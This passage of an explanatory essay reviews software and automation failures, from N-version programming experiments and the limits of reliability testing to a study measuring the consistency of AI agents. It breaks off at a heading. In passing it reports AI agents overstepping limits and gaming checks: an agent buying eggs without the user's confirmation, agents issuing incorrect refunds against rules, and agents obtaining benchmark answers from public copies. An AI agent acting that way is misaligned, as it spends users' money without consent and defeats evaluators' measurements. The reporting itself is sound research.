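| Mars Climate Orbiter (1999) | Yes | No | Partly | A second calculation existed, but nobody used it | Coding fault |
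| Knight (2012) | Arguable | No | Partly | No | Fits badly |
| Boeing 787 generator units (2015) | No failure reported in flight | Yes | Yes | No, if all four started together | Hidden limit |
| GPS time (2016) | Yes | In part | No | Yes | Probably a coding fault |
| Airbus A350 network (2017) | Yes | No | No | Sometimes | Probably a hidden limit |
| New York wireless network (2019) | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Only until stored data expired | Fits badly |
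| UK flight plans (2023) | Yes | No | No | No | Coding fault |
| CrowdStrike (2024) | Yes | No | No | None reported | Coding fault |
| AWS (2025) | Yes | No | None reported | No; it helped cause the race | Probably a coding fault |
| Airbus A320 (2025) | Yes | No | No | Partly at best | Unknown |

### Cases that fit badly

Knight's retired function had lost its counter, which would be a coding fault if any specification still applied to it. The server that missed the update also had a hidden limit, since it was safe only while the flag was off. But a technician's not installing the new program was the immediate cause, and neither description includes it. New York's wireless network also failed because nobody had installed an update, which was already on sale. The three classes describe defects in software, but in both these cases the right software existed and the machine was running an older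 version.

The A320 case does not fit well with the others because investigators have not established the cause. It could be a faulty specification, a coding fault or an ordinary hardware failure.

No case in the table came purely from a faulty specification, although Ariane 5, where a specified rule shut down both inertial units, comes close. Fourteen well-known failures are not a fair sample, so they cannot show whether Leveson is right that most software-related accidents come from errors in requirements.

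### The count against each assertion

Ten of the fourteen failures happened inside the declared domain, which contradicts the claim that failures occur only outside it. Someone defending that claim could dispute two of the ten, Ariane 5 because its inertial unit came from another rocket and the A320 because a part may have broken. The other eight would still refute it, since one counterexample is enough.

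Only in the 787 and New York cases had somebody clearly written down the limit beforehand. The GPS specification did so in part, by giving each set of values a validity period. The lack of a written limit is unsurprising for coding faults, because they cause failures within the range of conditions the software is meant to handle. Engineers usually repair such a fault once they find it, and document it only as a stopgap, as AECL did when it told hospitals to disable the cursor-up key.

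Operators had a usable warning in the same two cases, but those in New York did not act on theirs. Knight's staff and the Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators had signs of trouble that they could not interpret or did not read. Only the 787's generator units fit the claim reasonably well, though nobody had declared the limit when the aircraft entered service.

Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule and Knowledge Taxonomy*, distinguish open systems, such as street traffic, from closed ones, such as a lift, and consider closed systems good candidates for automation because engineers can define and measure their interaction with the outside world. Most systems in the table are fairly closed by this standard. But in six cases (Therac-25, AT&T, Patriot, the 787, the A350 and AWS) the trigger was the relative timing of events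 or the time since the last restart. A correct description of the surroundings would not have revealed these triggers.

Redundancy mostly failed because the spare ran the same program as the main unit, so one fault could disable both (the q term in pⁿ + q). Backups were more useful when they differed from the main system, as the networks of AT&T's rivals and the Therac-20's independent circuits did.

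### What counts as an automation failure

Operators seldom need to know which component contains a fault. According to van Paassen and colleagues, operators care about what the automation does, so they see any loss of support or erroneous behaviour as a failure of the automation. Researchers who study operators have often used a narrower idea of failure. In a common kind of experiment, an automatic aid stops working or gives a wrong answer for no visible reason, and the researchers measure how well people cope.

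Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that this idea is too narrow. Their article, in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, reviews three aviation events in which the main problem was not a sudden loss of automation:

- **Boeing 737 MAX.** Software called MCAS pushed the nose down for 8.5 seconds at a time when a sensor reported that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted. In two crashes the sensor was wrong, and the software did what its designers had programmed.
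- **Turkish Airlines Flight 1951.** The automatic throttle wrongly entered the mode for the last moments before touchdown and reduced power, while the autopilot kept flying.
- **Qantas Flight 72.** Electronics on board sent some data with the wrong label, and the resulting brief errors got past the checks on the data.

Skraaning and Jamieson also think that counting every human misconception about automation as a failure would be too broad, because researchers could not agree on what they were testing. They propose three categories in between. An *elementary failure* is an isolated failure of one component or function, such as a programming error or broken hardware. A *systemic failure* arises from the interplay of equipment, logic and functions, as when sound logic acts on a bad sensor reading. A *breakdown of human–automation interaction* comes from a design that people cannot follow, for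 example because it has hidden modes. They list human and organisational slips and misconceptions separately.

The best evidence that experiments are unrepresentative comes from a commentary by Kanaan and Donmez. They reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and sorted 93 failure events into the categories. The experiments were narrow, since most of the events were interaction breakdowns and only two studies used systemic failures. But as Skraaning and Jamieson acknowledge, this result does not fit their impression that researchers rely almost entirely on sudden, unexplained loss of function.

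### Objections and the rejoinder

The journal published fifteen commentaries. Endsley objected that the scheme does not separate causes from effects, that it blames operators for slips that design or management causes, and that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the different categories. In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson answered that a classification does not have to model causes, and that their original list attributed most slips to factors such as poor usability, inadequate training and excessive workload. They accepted her point about evidence and said that they were running simulator studies of how nuclear plant operators respond to systemic failures. The lack of evidence was her most serious objection, because the scheme is meant to improve experiments and would do little for them if operators responded to every category in the same way.

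Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubted that safety research needs such a classification to make progress. She worried that after an accident, the label "automation failure" would lead people to blame the technology and "human performance challenges" would lead them to blame the operators, while organisations and regulators escaped scrutiny. She thought the scheme could still help people who test systems, but preferred that its labels overlap. Skraaning and Jamieson reworded parts of the scheme to discourage misplaced blame.

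Cooke, in a commentary titled *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, welcomed the term "systemic automation failures" but wanted researchers to study how whole systems of people and machines respond. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that such breadth is hard to reproduce even in realistic simulators. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argued that human-factors specialists should mainly specify how an interface conveys what the automation is doing, whether it has failed or is performing as designed. Skraaning and Jamieson considered this too limited because designers would first need to know which kinds of failure recur.

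Roth's commentary drew on the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident of 2011 to add new kinds of failure. Similar reactors fared differently in the same disaster, and she described "race" and "corner" conditions in the automation that led to the differences. Engineers usually use "race" for a situation whose result depends on which event happens first, and "corner condition" for an unusual combination of circumstances.

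The emergency cooling at Unit 1 shows how the order of events might matter. According to Modern Power Systems, valves in its isolation condenser were designed to shut automatically when power was lost. If one power supply controls the signal to close a valve and another drives its motor, the valve's final position depends on which supply fails first. Japan's science council, SCJ (2017), estimated that the valves closed almost completely and that the condenser then stopped working. Operators did not discover from the indicator lamps that two valves were closed until some power temporarily returned. As on Ariane 5, an automatic shutdown removed a function that the system still needed.

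Roth also described failures that occur when designers do not foresee a situation, which resemble the faulty specification in the lift example. Skraaning and Jamieson agreed that they should have included such failures from the start. Roth thought it "perhaps not of highest importance" whether her examples fitted their categories exactly.

### The categories applied to two cases

The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter resembles the aviation events. JPL's navigation software worked as designed but received wrong figures from SM_FORCES, which makes the loss a systemic failure. If one regards SM_FORCES alone as the automation, the loss was an elementary failure, a programming error in one component. The classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, one of the difficulties Chiou raised.

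All three categories apply to the Therac-25 accidents at Tyler. The race condition was a programming error, and two parts of the machine, the turntable and the beam, were set for different treatments. The interaction with the operator also failed, because the screen showed the corrected settings as confirmed and the error message was obscure. This supports Chiou's suggestion of overlapping labels.

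The table classes both cases as coding faults, but the navigators could see a discrepancy and investigate it, whereas the Tyler operator saw nothing wrong until the first overdose. Neither case involved a sudden loss of function, so researchers would learn little about how people cope with either from an experiment in which an aid stops working.

### What operators could have learned

Loft, another commentator, criticised experiments, including his own, for presenting failures at random, so that participants can learn only how often the automation fails. In the aviation and defence settings he has observed, reliability depends on the context, and people learn when they will need to intervene. Operators can learn this only if they can see the condition that causes failures and it occurs more than once.

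Some cases met both requirements. The failures at Tyler and Chicago followed typing sequences that people could repeat, the orbiter's navigators had a discrepancy at every thruster firing, and Patriot crews with recorders could have watched the range gate drift. Even in these cases, people learned of the limit only through an accident, a specialist or extra equipment.

In most of the other cases, operators could not learn from the triggering condition because they could not see it. Airline crews cannot see a counter, AT&T's staff could not see two messages arriving a hundredth of a second apart, and CrowdStrike's customers could not see that a file used its 21st field. The pilots of Flight 1230 had clear weather and no warning. Ariane 5 had no earlier flights to learn from.

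A long record without trouble is also less reassuring than it looks. If a program fails with probability p on each use, independently of earlier uses, the chance that it survives n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

After 15 million flight plans without losing both systems, NATS could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about one in 5 million plans. At its volume of traffic, that still allows for a stoppage every 20 months. The calculation also assumes that future plans resemble past ones and that the program stays the same, but NATS's program changed.

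Failures can be rarer still. The failure behind Qantas Flight 72 had occurred only three times in more than 128 million hours of unit operation (RealKM, 2017). That is about once in 43 million hours, while a pilot might fly 20,000 hours in a career.

Some people learned the wrong habits from experience, as when Therac-25 operators carried on after malfunctions and Knight's staff ignored automatic emails. People may also blame themselves for a system's failure. Cooke describes an experiment with simulated drone missions in which a person secretly played an autonomous team member that made mistakes. When a display failed, the human team members shared information to work around it. When the supposed autonomous member failed, they kept repeating their requests or gave up, and some assumed they were at fault because an artificial intelligence should know better.

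Better displays would have helped in some cases, as Mumaw's argument implies. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that a person watching the faulty sensor on the 737 MAX would have seen it indicate a stall from the start of a normal climb, and would have suspected the sensor. The pilots' instruments did not show that reading. A better display would not have helped NATS, because nobody knew the flight plan was dangerous.

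For such cases, Skraaning and Jamieson suspect that operators need practice in solving problems as well as in following procedures. People can sometimes recover a system without understanding the fault, as engineers at NATS did by setting aside one flight plan. But familiar remedies can do harm, as happened when Knight went back to its earlier software.

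## Experiments and field data on where software faults lie

The failures from the Therac-25 to the A320 are well known because something went wrong, whereas successful operation leads to no inquiry. These cases can therefore show that software fails inside its declared domain, but not how often. Someone defending engineered automation could accept them all and still say that such failures are extremely rare. Testing this weaker claim requires a count of failures and a measure of how long the software ran without any.

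Most collections of fault reports don't record how many people were using the program. Derek Jones, who studies data on software engineering, complained on a safety mailing list that the faults "just magically appear" (Jones, 2020, *What do we know about software reliability?*). Newer data sets count downloads or page views, measures he considers far from perfect.

### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

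IBM is a well-known exception because it charged customers by machine usage and so knew how long its programs had run. Edward Adams of IBM used such records in a 1984 paper. Jones calls the data set tiny, but one of the few that anyone can consult.

Adams wanted to know whether customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet caused them problems. He gave each fault a rate, meaning how often it would cause a problem in a given running time, and found that most of the benefit of fixing faults came from removing a fairly small number of high-rate faults, which customers met early. After some hundreds of months of use, a typical customer was better off waiting for a problem than installing every fix, partly because fixes can introduce new faults.

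*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of execution. A single customer would almost certainly never encounter a particular one of these faults. But if 10,000 customers ran the program continuously, that fault would cause an error twice a year, and on a million machines it would do so 200 times a year.

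In *Software reliability*, Nagel and Skrivan (1982) ran laboratory programs repeatedly on random inputs to estimate how often each fault caused a failure, and found that the rates varied widely. As they removed faults from one program, its successive versions failed on 98%, 11%, 0.26%, 0.21%, 0.12% and 0.08% of inputs.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Researchers in the 1970s proposed N-version programming to guard against common-cause failures. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a system with three versions should hardly ever be wrong.

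Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the full report of a 1984 experiment that tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which examined up to 100 radar points and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Each input required 241 yes-or-no results, and a version failed on an input if any of them was wrong.

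Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

Some coincidences would happen even if the versions were independent. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, then

P(none fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P(exactly one fails) = P(none fails) × Σ pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ)

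and the chance that two or more fail is whatever remains. With the measured failure rates, this comes to about 127 inputs in a million. The actual number was ten times higher, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

Voting still reduced failures, from about 700 inputs in a million for a single version to about 40 for a group of three. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one input in a million. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini also see clear evidence that different versions bring some gain in reliability over a single one.

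### What the mistakes looked like

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs after qualification testing. The programs averaged 554 lines, so this is about three faults per thousand lines. Fault counts are a poor guide to reliability, however. The version with the most faults, seven, failed 883 times, while another with three failed 9,656 times.

Some of the mistakes were crude. One programmer wrote y[i] instead of y[j], so the program used the wrong coordinate for a point. This fault caused only 1,297 failures in a million tests. At that rate, a fault has about a 77% chance of causing no failures in 200 random tests.

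About half of the faults involved more than one program, and these were generally subtler. One was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one point between the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 degrees, or if it is 180 degrees because that point lies between the others. More than one programmer overlooked one of these possibilities. The mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

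Knight and Leveson suspected that different people make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They did not think the specification was to blame. Another possible reason is that compilers and tests catch random slips but miss shared misunderstandings.

### The argument over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first publishing their results. The critics' case is known here mostly from quotations that Knight and Leveson selected, but the objections are clear enough.

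The critics said that students using a "casual programming process" had produced poor programs, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. The experimenters replied that their versions were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates had been published. A participant with more than ten years of professional experience had also made errors that coincided with those of a student who had none.

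Their best evidence is a NASA study of 20 versions, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended. According to the reply, the study reached the same conclusion about independence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports the study. The comparison below uses the failure rates in the reply, including those from an earlier UCLA experiment by John Kelly.

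| Experiment | Versions | Failure rate of one version | Failure rate of three voting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | About 18 times |
| NASA | 20 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | About 30 times |
| Kelly | 18 | 0.27 | 0.20 | About 1.4 times |

Kelly's inputs may have been deliberately difficult, so his high rates are not a fair measure of ordinary use.

The critics also pointed to a later UCLA experiment with six versions, which had only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that a voter compares outputs, so two programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, and that the UCLA team had not published the failure rates needed to check for this. They added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

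Mark Joseph, one of Avizienis's former students, argued that a system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of versions make *similar* errors at the same time. If they disagree, the voter can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is true of a rocket in flight, but their own 1986 paper describes a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. Joseph's objection therefore has merit where stopping is safe, because versions that fail at the same time are still useful if their errors differ.

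The experimenters cautioned that their result came from a single application and might not hold for others. The programs were also tiny by industrial standards, and many faults in large systems lie in the connections between parts.

### The shape of a failure region

In work included in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), Paul Ammann and John Knight used the same programs to examine failure regions directly. They took an input on which a version failed, held most of its numbers fixed and varied two of them across a fine grid. Marking every grid point where the program gave a wrong answer produced a two-dimensional slice through the failure region.

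At the resolution used, every point inside a region's boundary caused a failure. The regions differed widely in size. The grid points were 0.2 apart for one fault and a millionth apart for another, on radar coordinates that ran from −40 to 40. The larger slice had about 40 billion times the area of the smaller. A tester could try values very close to the smaller region and see no failure.

Ammann and Knight thought a small region might also be easy to escape. If a program's answer fails a check, the system can move each radar point by a tiny random amount, within the radar's accuracy, and run the same program again. They tried this on seven faults, with shifts of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. For four of them, a single retry removed all the failures, even with the smallest shift. For the fault with the large region, three retries with the largest shift removed only a quarter of the failures.

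Retrying a failed program helps only if something changes between attempts. FPRSA-R, the flight-plan system at NATS, received the identical flight plan after each restart and stopped every time. A program with a race condition might succeed on a second attempt because the timing will be different, as the computer scientist Jim Gray observed in commercial systems. Changing the input might also avoid a failure, but few people would want a computer to alter a flight plan at random.

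Susan Brilliant and Knight also compared the failure regions of faults in different versions. The regions seldom matched exactly. More often they overlapped in part, so two versions gave the same wrong answer on some inputs and failed separately on others. Testers who have no oracle and compare several versions instead can find a fault whenever the versions disagree, but not on inputs where every version makes the same mistake.

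### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They also note that the requirement excludes software faults, which they think is unreasonable wherever engineers quantify other risks.

The obvious way to check the number is to run the system and wait. A unit that fails once in 10⁹ hours would take about 114,000 years, on average, to fail the first time. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, work through a stricter example, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, and show how extra test units shorten the wait:

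| Units on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure is also too little evidence for a precise estimate. Under the rule used for NATS's flight plans, p ≈ 3 ÷ n, it takes three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Engineers usually test a program, repair the faults they find and test again, and they can use the improvement to predict the repaired program's reliability. This does not help enough, because the faults that cause failures most often appear early and the rest take longer and longer to find. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the expected time to the next failure was 1/22 of the total testing time after 40 failures and only 1/70 after 130.

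Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in Nagel and Skrivan's program, in which each repair removed about three-quarters of the remaining failure probability. If the trend held, engineers would have to remove 23 faults for a program receiving ten inputs a second to reach airliner-level reliability. Finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years, and nobody can check whether the trend would hold that far.

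### What a record without failures is worth

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what people can conclude from a program that has run for t hours without failing. Suppose they know nothing else about it, and treat every possible failure rate λ as equally plausible beforehand. The chance that a program with rate λ survives t hours is e^(−λt). After it has survived them, the probability density for λ becomes

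t × e^(−λt),

so low rates are now more plausible than high ones. The chance of surviving a further s hours is the average of e^(−λs) over that density:

∫ e^(−λs) × t × e^(−λt) dλ = t ÷ (t + s), with λ running from zero to infinity.

A program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t. AECL gave a figure of 2,700 hours for the Therac-25, which implies an even chance of another 2,700 without a failure. The chance of a failure in the next hour is about 1/t, so showing that the risk is as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour requires about 10⁹ hours without a failure.

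The result depends only slightly on which failure rates are assumed to be plausible beforehand. Another common assumption, which favours low rates, raises the figure from one half to 71%. Only strong evidence from other sources could make a large difference, and engineers' usual evidence is a good development process, a simple design or a record with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining such evidence would raise the level they could justify, but not far enough.

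*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) argues that N-version programming reduces the testing needed only if the versions can be assumed to fail independently. Its example has three voting versions that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs, a rate testers could check in a reasonable time. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together on a given run is about 3 × 10⁻¹², and the system's probability of failure in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without independence, that hourly probability could lie anywhere between zero and about 1%. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to measure their rate, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

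Testing can be feasible for a system that acts rarely. If a program processes one input a month and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a test time of 16 days. An emergency shutdown system might come close to this, but flight control does not because it processes ten or more inputs a second. The estimate assumes that somebody can quickly tell whether each answer is correct.

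### Proof, and what it leaves out

A proof can cover every input at once. The best-known test of how much this helps involves C compilers, which translate C code into processor instructions. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah described three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs, a form of the comparison testing that Brilliant and Knight had studied. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for some.

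One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had written a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves as the original prescribes. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no case in which the then-current version of CompCert produced wrong code. The bugs it had found in earlier versions were in parts that the proof did not cover. One came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on the size of a number inside an instruction.

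This is strong evidence that proof removes coding faults. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, not that the specification describes the processor, the rocket or the patient correctly. CompCert also took years of specialist work, and a compiler has an unusually precise job. Few people could specify an air traffic system so exactly.

The bugs Csmith finds in ordinary compilers show that failure regions exist, but programmers may seldom enter them, because Csmith's programs look nothing like the code people write. In 2020, Vsevolod Livinskii and colleagues reported that a newer random program generator had exposed more than 220 further bugs in GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler, which millions of people had been using for years.

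### How far the old data still applies

The arithmetic of testing still applies to any program whose reliability people try to infer by watching it run, but the measured quantities are more dated. The figure of three faults per thousand lines comes from student Pascal programs of a few hundred lines. Many modern compilers warn about one of the faults, a function that never set its result on one path, but such warnings don't help against a misunderstanding of geometry.

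The finding that fault rates vary enormously is better supported, because it appeared in IBM's field data, Nagel and Skrivan's laboratory experiments and the launch programs. Rare faults matter more now that software runs on more machines. A supplier with a few thousand customers could ignore a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of use, but CrowdStrike's update reached at least 8.5 million computers. Frequent updates may also replace a program before it accumulates the hundreds of months of use that Adams had in mind.

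Both sets of results apply to random inputs drawn from normal use. The small size of a failure region gives much less protection against an attacker, who searches for it on purpose.

N-version programming may get another trial. Cost was the old obstacle, but language models have made programs cheap to write, and according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to generate many versions from one specification. Whether these versions fail independently still has to be measured. There is reason to expect shared faults if one model writes them all, since Knight and Leveson's programmers, who lived up to 3,000 miles apart and many of whom had never met, made the same mistakes.

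## How learned systems fail on ordinary inputs

Learned models, like conventional software with a bug, fail on some inputs and not others, but usually nobody can point to the instruction responsible. Some of these failures come from changes in the world after training, but others happen on the kind of input the system was built for. OpenAI's Operator is an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, and shopping was one of its intended uses. In 2025, it spent $31 on a dozen eggs without the user's confirmation, one of several incidents that Rabanser and colleagues cite.

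### What the National Academies attribute to machine learning

The National Academies describe risks, starting with errors of perception, that they call non-existent or minimal in traditional systems. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's perception system kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, which delayed braking. Pedestrians are ordinary inputs for a self-driving car, but nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like, so engineers train a model on examples.

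The crash was partly due to engineers' decisions about how to use the model's output. According to the NTSB's accident report, the car's software stopped using an object's earlier movements whenever it reclassified the object, so it could not determine that the pedestrian was crossing. The design also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

In medicine, the National Academies identify noisy inputs as one source of error, such as ultrasound scans whose quality depends on the operator's experience and the patient's cooperation. Another source is data-set shift, a difference between the training data and the data in use. Models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines, and systems that diagnose pneumonia or retinal disease do worse at hospitals that didn't supply their training data. A hospital can use such a system on chest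 scans, as intended, and still exceed what the model learned. The model has a hidden limit, as Ariane 5's inertial unit did, but an engineer can't read the model's limit off as a number.

Bad sensor data also misleads software written to a specification, as it did on the Boeing 737 MAX, so "non-existent" is too strong. The National Academies' list also includes deliberate attacks, such as stickers that made a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, which are weak evidence about ordinary use. The National Academies also report that companies running self-driving vehicles have filed more than 3,000 crash reports since 2021, but do not report how far the vehicles drove or what caused each crash.

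### Fifteen models, five attempts at each task

Rabanser and colleagues measured failures by repeating the same tasks under controlled conditions. They tested models released between early 2024 and mid-2026:

- From OpenAI, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 in two settings, and GPT-5.5.
- From Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.
- From Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

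Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with known answers. The team used 165 questions from GAIA that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer service representative and can issue refunds or change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

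Every agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the team set the temperature to zero, which stops a model from picking its words at random. The results still varied because the servers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on the order of the operations and on how many requests the server is handling at once. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users set the temperature, so their default settings may have added to the variation.

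The team then changed the conditions. They had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways without changing its meaning, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered the names and formats of the data. They also asked each agent how confident it was after it finished. From all this they calculated twelve metrics:

| Group | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs succeed or fail alike, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
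| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the request is reworded |
| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher on tasks the agent solves, and a combined score |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the breaches are |

All scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups. Safety stays separate, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

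### How the consistency score works

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it tries a task. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the score for that task is

(2p − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that the agent solves half the time scores (2 × 0.5 − 1)² = 0. A task it solves 90% of the time scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.8² = 0.64. A task it always solves scores 1, and so does one it always fails.

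This score separates agents that have the same accuracy. Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of attempts. One always solves the same 60% of the tasks and always fails the rest, so it scores 1. The other solves every task 60% of the time, so it scores (0.2)² = 0.04. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but this would not work for the second, which is equally unreliable on every task.

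The score is easier to interpret as a rate of disagreement. With five attempts per task and a score of C, two different attempts at the same task end differently in a share of cases equal to

(1 − C) × 5/8.

For example, four successes and one failure score 0.36. Four of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain the failure, which matches (1 − 0.36) × 5/8 = 0.4.

According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' own website, the team's first version of this metric overestimated the spread of results by a factor of 5/4 with five attempts. Any task with mixed results therefore got a negative score, which the formula set to zero. A task with one failure in five attempts scored the same as a task with two, but the scores still looked plausible. Four readers independently noticed the mistake. The team also found and closed three ways agents could get GAIA's answers, including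 from copies on public websites.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

In the corrected results on the Princeton website, the fifteen agents' accuracy across both benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and their overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Their outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, which by the formula above means that two attempts at the same task ended differently 8% to 28% of the time, depending on the agent.

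Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. The τ-bench figures for three models illustrate this in detail. They come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
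| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Consistency, all four metrics | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points, but the rate at which two attempts disagreed fell only from about 13% to 11%. On GAIA, which is harder, Princeton's *Agent* reports that GPT-5.5 reached 62.8% accuracy, a reliability of 0.79 and a consistency of only 0.61.

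The overall score is a poor measure of how fast reliability has improved. Robustness was already close to its maximum for Claude 3 Haiku, so a third of the score had almost no room to rise. More than four-fifths of the gain from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 came from predictability, which partly measures accuracy. Predictability equals 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, so an agent that always states 100% confidence scores exactly its accuracy. Outcome consistency has neither problem, and its slow improvement is better evidence that reliability has improved slowly.

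Most agents handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but rewording the request reduced some agents' accuracy much more. Across the fifteen agents tested, accuracy on reworded tasks was between 76% and 96% of accuracy on the original tasks. This matters to users because people ordinarily phrase the same request in many ways.

An agent's stated confidence is also a weak warning of failure. Many recent models are better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but that doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Between a task that it solved and one that it failed, an agent had stated higher confidence in the solved one 54% to 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The most accurate of the fifteen agents scored 54%.

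Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to solve a problem. Agents also tended to repeat the same kinds of actions in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. On the safety metrics, newer models broke far fewer rules. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule on about 64% of tasks, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.5. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations.

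The study covers only two benchmarks, one of them with 26 tasks, and uses a single agent program for each. GPT-4o judged the breaches of safety rules, and it makes mistakes too. Princeton added GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in the final version and found them no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, but did not test Claude Opus 4.8. Stronger models have come out since, and these results cannot show whether they are more consistent.

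Engineers define reliability as the probability of working without failure for a given time under given conditions. Measuring it requires an agreed definition of failure, an operational profile and a bounded set of conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents currently lack all three, and they do not claim to have measured reliability in this sense. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, and it can meet web pages and requests that nobody listed beforehand. If the formula used for the lift were applied to an agent, nobody would know p(x) or have a complete list of the possible values of x.

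### Waymo and stopped school buses

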